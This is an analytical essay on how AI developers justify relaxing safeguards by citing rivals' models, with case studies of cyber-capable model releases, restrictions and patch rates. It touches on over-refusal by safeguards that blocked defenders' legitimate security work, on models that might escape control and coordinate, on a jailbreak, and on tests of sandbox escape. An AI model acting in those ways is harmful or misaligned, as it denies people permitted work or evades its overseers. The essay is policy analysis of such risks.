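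There is good reason to treat weight security and product safeguards differently. Thieves gain little by stealing weights when they can download an equally capable model, but a company that relaxes the safeguards on a popular product may help people who would never have set up an open-weight model themselves. The security exception offers little to a developer whose model is well ahead of the open ones, since thieves would get a more capable model than any they could download.

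The Code also requires companies to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must base these tiers on capabilities, but may add risk estimates and other measures. A tier based only on capabilities would stay the same whatever competitors released, but one that included a risk estimate could depend on the baseline.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but this requirement does not specify a baseline. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles a no-AI baseline, but it covers only information, not attacks that an agent carries out. SB 53 therefore leaves developers considerable freedom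 over which rival models to include in their baseline.

In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the European Code, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, according to Williams and Freund. A change to a voluntary policy therefore doesn't necessarily change what a company must do by law.

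The UK has no comparable law for frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum cites the UK's National Risk Register as a possible model for defining severe risks. The register classifies an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. This threshold is absolute, so it doesn't depend on how much any one AI model contributed.

### The case for relaxing safeguards

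OpenAI argues that a rival's unsafe release raises the baseline risk and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Google DeepMind thinks some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. If every attacker can easily use an equally capable model without safeguards, blocking them on one product won't reduce the number of attacks.

Safeguards also have drawbacks. They can block legitimate work by security researchers, and they use computing power. Constantin reports an overhead of about 20 per cent for OpenAI's new monitoring. If a safeguard prevents no harm, its users and developer bear these drawbacks without any benefit.

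Anthropic argues more broadly that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument is less convincing for small safeguards than for long pauses, since a company can add a filter or restrict a few dangerous uses without falling far behind.

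These arguments have drawn some hostile responses. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models if another developer releases one first. Williams and Freund were also worried at first but came to see the change more favourably. They note that the earlier exception already made Anthropic's commitments conditional. They think admitting this openly is better than retaining a promise the company would not honour, especially since the old exception gave it an incentive to argue that its extra risk was small even when it wasn't.

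### Three judgements a company must get right

Before a company relaxes its safeguards, it has to judge that another model is as dangerous as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that matching those weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues think each judgement could easily be wrong.

Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model definitely needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company may have to rely on public claims, which can be incomplete or exaggerated and often come from different tests. A company that overestimated what a rival's model can do would relax its own safeguards too soon.

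This is less of a problem with open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them. But a company that wants to relax its safeguards still has an incentive to cite the nearly saturated CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 looks as good as leading closed models, rather than ExploitGym, where it is far behind.

Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. Competitors may keep some secret, and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal them all. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of testing their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to judge another company's reliably. Open-weight models are again easier to judge, because a skilled attacker can often remove their safeguards.

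Even if both judgements are correct, the total risk may rise. A second, equally accessible model adds no risk only if attackers know which of the two is more dangerous, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. In Dualuse's tests, two open-weight models often succeeded on different intrusions, which supports the view that attackers can gain from using both.

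A hypothetical example shows how much switching can matter. Suppose 1,000 people attempt an intrusion. 200 use an open-weight agent and succeed 30 per cent of the time, while 800 use a popular closed model and succeed 20 per cent of the time because of its safeguards, which gives 220 successes in total. If the developer relaxes the safeguards and the closed model's users also succeed 30 per cent of the time, the total rises to 300, an increase of 36 per cent. Those 800 people could already have had that success rate by switching to the open-weight agent, which is free to download, but they hadn't switched.

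If all 1,000 attackers had already switched to the open-weight agent, there would have been 300 successes with or without the safeguards. The argument for relaxing the safeguards therefore depends on what attackers actually use, and there is little good evidence about that.

Other kinds of risk depend even more on how many people use a model. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice or worsens somebody's mental illness, its users are no safer because a competitor is equally harmful. For loss of control, each additional unsafe model may add to the chance of disaster. Models that escape control might also share code and strategies, which would make them more dangerous together than separately.

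### How permitted increases add up

A company could get all of these judgements right and still contribute to "risk creep", the gradual build-up of small increases in risk that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. The Forum adds that an irresponsible developer can raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. The next company then compares its model with that higher baseline, and may raise it again with its own release.

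Williams and colleagues describe the same slow build-up, and also a faster decline in which one company abandons a safety standard and others quickly follow to stay competitive. The least responsible company then effectively sets the industry's standard. A regulator could interrupt either process, but only if someone were already monitoring the total risk.

Pointing to competitors might not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare such a company to one of five mine operators who each exposed the same worker to asbestos, when exposure at any two of the mines would have caused the disease. Each operator could truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some courts would hold all five liable. A company that recognised a risk and later weakened its safeguards would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

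Such comparisons are unusual in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower safety standards because a competitor had more fatal accidents. Research on dangerous viruses is a closer parallel, because one more laboratory may add little risk if many already work with the same virus. But that research has strict official oversight, which most AI development still lacks.

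### Conditions that could limit the damage

These provisions could be safer if they required a company to announce any change, stay more protective than the competitor it cites, and limit total risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's and Anthropic's texts contain some of these conditions.

| Condition | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Must acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards | Must explain its reasoning in a Risk Report if marginal risk partly justifies going ahead |
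| More protection than the rival | Yes, with information to support the claim | No general promise, but must match or exceed rivals in some cases |
| Limit on total risk | No fixed limit, but overall risk must not rise "meaningfully" | Must report absolute risk, with a limit only in special cases |

The passages that Williams and colleagues quote from the other four frameworks contain none of these conditions.

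Public notice lets outsiders challenge a decision but doesn't prevent a bad one. Anthropic promises to say so if it thinks its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other models. But Anthropic writes the reports itself. It must get an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that could largely automate AI research and leaves out information readers would need to judge the risk.

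A company can weaken its safeguards a lot and still be more protective than a rival. If a competitor's safeguards block half of all attacks, a company that blocks 95 per cent could reduce this to 51 per cent. The share of attacks that get through on its own product would then rise from 5 to 49 per cent, almost ten times as many. OpenAI's condition on overall risk might rule out such a large change, but its framework does not give a figure for a "meaningful" increase.

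Under its earlier policy, Anthropic also promised more conservative safeguards than the other developer's, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded. The current policy replaces this promise with commitments that take into account competitors' stronger safeguards as well as their weaker ones. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release to do so. This gives companies some reason to improve their safeguards, but it doesn't stop safeguards from getting weaker when no competitor has better ones.

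The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem, and share enough information for others to check that they comply. This would prevent a company from falling below the prevailing standard, but the standard itself could still decline.

Only an absolute limit would address that problem directly, and Anthropic has one for a narrow case. If it clearly leads its competitors in developing a model that could largely automate AI research, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so the limit applies only while competitive pressure is weakest.

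A cumulative limit would be less demanding than a full estimate of absolute risk. Suppose a rule lets each model raise attackers' success rate by up to 3 percentage points, but limits the total rise since a fixed date to 5 points. If two successive models each added 3 points, both would meet the per-model limit, but the second would bring the total to 6 points and exceed the cumulative limit. Developers would have to agree on the starting date and count one another's releases. If the limit applied to each company separately, six companies could add 30 points between them.

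## Release and access decisions since 2025

Company frameworks leave a good deal to judgement, especially on cyber offence, so this section looks at what developers and the US government have decided in practice. OpenAI defended its release of gpt-oss partly by arguing that it added little beyond existing models, and Anthropic used a similar argument against a government order in June 2026. In the other cases, the published evidence mostly compares a new model with its developer's earlier ones or with closed rivals. Those comparisons don't show what the model would add for an attacker who already has an open-weight agent.

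### gpt-oss, August 2025

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss contributed to its decision to publish the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives two reasons for judging the marginal risk small. First, even the specially trained copy stayed below o3, which was itself below OpenAI's High level. Second, open-weight models of similar ability already existed. OpenAI had tested the second claim only in biology, so its case on cyber offence rested on gpt-oss being too weak to cause severe harm, not on a comparison with other open-weight models.

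OpenAI says it gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could not meaningfully intervene after release. That makes some sense, since a developer that permanently raises the baseline needs to know by how much. But a mistake about absolute risk would be just as permanent. According to the paper, even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

### Mythos Preview, April 2026

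Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. The *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Those abilities would help attackers as well as defenders if anyone could use the model. Anthropic's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

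In one of the tests cited, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos Preview exploited four different vulnerabilities, while Claude Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. No frontier model had completed this attack before. Mythos Preview failed in another simulation, of industrial systems, and found no new way out of a properly secured test environment.

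This reasoning rested mostly on the model's absolute capabilities. Anthropic described a leap over earlier models, but the report's cyber chapter compares the model with other Claude models and gives no result for an open-weight agent. It therefore doesn't show how much capability the restriction withheld from an attacker already using the best open-weight model of April 2026.

Anthropic expected the restriction to provide a fair amount of time. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cast doubt on that estimate within a month. Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, that many companies would have such models in 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Z.ai put GLM-5.3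 online less than three months later. If Anthropic's own exploit counts are a good guide, both forecasts overestimated how long other companies would need.

In early June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, beyond the original 50 or so. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic also gave organisations that already had Mythos Preview access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

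The timing is a little surprising, because on 2 June Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. It wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's may have been strong but not precise, since Anthropic's head of product management called them "deliberately more conservative" and said they would also divert some legitimate security work.

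### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, though CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's summary, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

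According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the government was worried about a narrow jailbreak, which had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could do the same. This argument about marginal risk is a reasonable answer to a concern about one jailbreak, but it does not address what an attacker could do with a broader one.

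*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force the withdrawal of the two models, which returned on 1 July. The government cited national security authorities. The public accounts do not show whether officials compared the models with open-weight agents, or with anything else, before forcing the withdrawal or allowing the return.

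OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, also began with restrictions that the government had asked for. OpenAI says in its safety report that it previewed the model with a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, before releasing it more broadly.

### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. During that time it would test and strengthen the safeguards and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Axios reports that Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. It acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or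 used the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai cited benchmark scores, including one on ExploitBench that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as more than double GLM-5.2's. The release evidently raised the open-weight baseline by a lot, though not to the level of the best closed models. Z.ai's stated concern was the model's capability itself. The published accounts do not show whether it also considered how much the weights would help attackers who could already download Kimi K3.

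Fourteen days is little time to fix software. In Anthropic's Firefox study, published fixes took a median of 19 days to reach users, not counting the time needed to find the flaw and write the fix. The delay was perhaps more useful for testing the model's safeguards, but those matter little to an attacker who can modify the weights. The delay also seems to have applied only to the full model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while those weights were still due, reports that Z.ai had already released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash.

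OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai released the full weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of the month anyway. Epoch AI has since used the model to break into Firefox, though by early October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it.

### OpenAI's Critical models, September and November 2026

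Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early August after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access but no human direction, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise novel attacks on them.

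OpenAI justified the release by citing its safeguards. It had made Astra harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, trained it to be more cautious with users flagged as high-risk, and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers' agents used tools. The overview compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol throughout, as do the main results of Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In those results, the success rate on FrontierCyber's hard challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for Astra. Neither model solved any of the benchmark's elite challenges.

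OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber, Astra's security-tuned version, on 5 November, with the same Critical rating but to far fewer users. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated only High, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The first users were a select group within Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for approved customers who do advanced work such as simulating attacks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI planned to admit the rest of Daybreak Red within weeks.

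Astra and GPT-6 Cyber are both rated Critical, but OpenAI released Astra to the public and gave GPT-6 Cyber to only a few customers, so the rating alone doesn't explain who got access. The difference is probably because OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse less often on tasks that could serve either attackers or defenders. An ordinary customer's uplift from Astra depends on its safeguards, while GPT-6 Cyber's users can draw on more of the model's underlying ability.

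OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Cyber included working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same scaffold. This shows rapid progress between OpenAI's models. The public figures do not show how many of those 948 vulnerabilities GLM-5.3 could have exploited with the same scaffold and budget, so they do not establish the marginal value of restricting GPT-6 Cyber.

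### Anthropic's pause, November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (November 2026), announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, along with a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and said that no incident had prompted it. The condition for ending the release pause is absolute, because it concerns Anthropic's own filters and a rival's release would not satisfy it. It isn't clear whether any comparison with open-weight models influenced the decision.

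The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect of the release pause will depend on how long it lasts and on what other developers publish in the meantime.

### What a few months are worth

A lag of four to seven months can support arguments both for and against restricting a model. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Restriction can then be worthwhile even though temporary. The argument against restriction is that attackers will soon have an equivalent anyway, so it mainly keeps a useful tool from defenders who don't qualify for access.

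The protection from a head start depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. The table shows the share of relevant flaws that defenders would fix before attackers got an equally good model, if defenders knew about all of them on the first day and fixed half of the remaining ones in each period of a set length. It compares a two-week lead, like Z.ai's, with a lead of 143 days, roughly the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

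| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Fixed in two weeks | Fixed in 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 96% |
| 90 days | 10% | 67% |
| One year | 3% | 24% |

A few months are enough to remove most of the danger from these flaws if developers fix them quickly, but if fixes are slow, three-quarters of the flaws would still be open when attackers caught up. The actual protection would be smaller in both cases, because finding flaws also takes time and a fix doesn't protect users until they install it. Installing fixes promptly has become more urgent because GLM-5.3 can build exploits from published fixes.

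The case against restriction is strongest for defenders outside the access programmes. Axios reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate the July breach involving OpenAI's models, because safeguards on US frontier models had blocked its requests. By August, many other defenders were seeing high refusal rates. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced security tools, but its Project Glasswing had only about 200 members in June.

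O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, adds that companies able to pay for vetted access often depend on open-source software whose maintainers can't. These maintainers may receive many reports from other people's AI tools without having access to those tools themselves. The access programmes partly address this. Glasswing includes some maintainers, and Shao reports that OpenAI is extending early tests of Astra for defensive work to more organisations and to individual researchers.

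Defenders without access to Mythos Preview may also lose less than it seems. The model's clearest advantage over earlier public models was in building exploits rather than finding flaws. Attackers usually need a complete exploit, but defenders can often fix a flaw without one. Restricting the model may therefore have withheld more from attackers than from defenders, though defenders also use exploits to decide which reports to take seriously.

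It is also unclear how soon attackers use the models they can download. In June a security consultant told Axios that hackers wanted to use AI on a large scale but mostly lacked the skill, and that much AI-generated malware wasn't very good. If so, defenders would have more time than the lag between models suggests. By August, researchers at the security company Dream had found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios doesn't name the models behind those agents, so the case shows that attackers use open tools but not how quickly they adopt new open-weight models.

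The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the trusted partners, called extra time for trusted teams "a reasonable trade-off" when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI also argued in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) for getting frontier models to trusted defenders before attackers could use similar ones at scale. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products to these defenders, so they also have a commercial interest in giving them early access.

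### How much defenders fixed

Defenders used the time to search for flaws, and by early June Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Anthropic said in its June update that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, but it did not say how many of those found had been fixed.

Later figures suggest that the bottleneck remained. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4 per cent had a recorded fix. The true number of fixes is probably higher, since maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still lists as open, and partners may have repaired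 their own products without a public entry. Some reports may also have been too recent for anyone to have acted on them.

OpenAI's figures measure something different from Anthropic's, although they look far better. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* gives June counts of more than 70,000 findings marked as fixed and over 500,000 that automatic checks had classed as fixed. These counts are not limited to serious vulnerabilities, and an automatic check may record a finding as fixed when the code has merely changed. Comparing them with Anthropic's figures therefore would not show which programme worked better.

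Results vary a lot by product. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, and OpenAI says Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. Google fixed a serious flaw in Chrome that GPT-5.6 Cyber had found. But SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI was still working with maintainers on more than 400 flaws the same model had found in a well-known operating system kernel.

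Vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel can be found faster than they are fixed. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that found or reproduced 948 exploitable vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. The computing cost $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per vulnerability. According to Shao, 588 were previously unknown. Maintainers still have to review each patch, and the companies that distribute Linux have to pass it on to users. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" by the volume of AI-assisted findings. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* reported that two major versions of Linux, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, lacked fixes for a severe flaw that Anthropic had described.

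Organisations with large security teams and automatic updates, such as Mozilla and Google, therefore seem to have gained the most from early access. The evidence for volunteer projects is much less encouraging. These figures don't measure how many flaws the same defenders would have fixed without a head start, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the restrictions. They do suggest that paying people to review and install fixes would increase the value of a given head start more than finding another few thousand flaws would.

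### Reversible and irreversible choices

Anthropic changed who could use its most capable models four times between 2 June and 1 July. It admitted more partners, released a public version, disabled that version and then restored it. A developer can change access in this way only while it runs the model itself. It can start with limited access and widen it as its safeguards improve, or release a model and withdraw it if the safeguards fail.

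Withdrawing access to a model can affect more people than intended. An order aimed at foreign nationals cut off every customer for almost three weeks, including the defenders who had just received Mythos 5. The order could not undo anything users had already built, and it did not affect models elsewhere. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and no US order could have recalled the copies people downloaded.

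An open-weight developer has to make its choices before release. It can delay, give partners early access, publish a weaker version or keep the weights private. It can end a delay at any time but cannot recall published weights, so underestimating the danger costs more than it would with a closed model. Suppose a model causes $10 million in extra losses a month, and its developer notices after one month. A closed developer that withdraws the model limits the loss to about $10 million. If the weights are public, the losses continue, and they are attributable to the release until somebody else would have published an equally capable model. If that would have taken six months, the release costs $60 million.

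The same calculation shows why open-weight developers find marginal arguments attractive. If a rival will publish an equally capable model next week, the extra loss is only about $2.5 million. But the developer has to predict the rival's release correctly, and the rival may be reasoning the same way about the developer.
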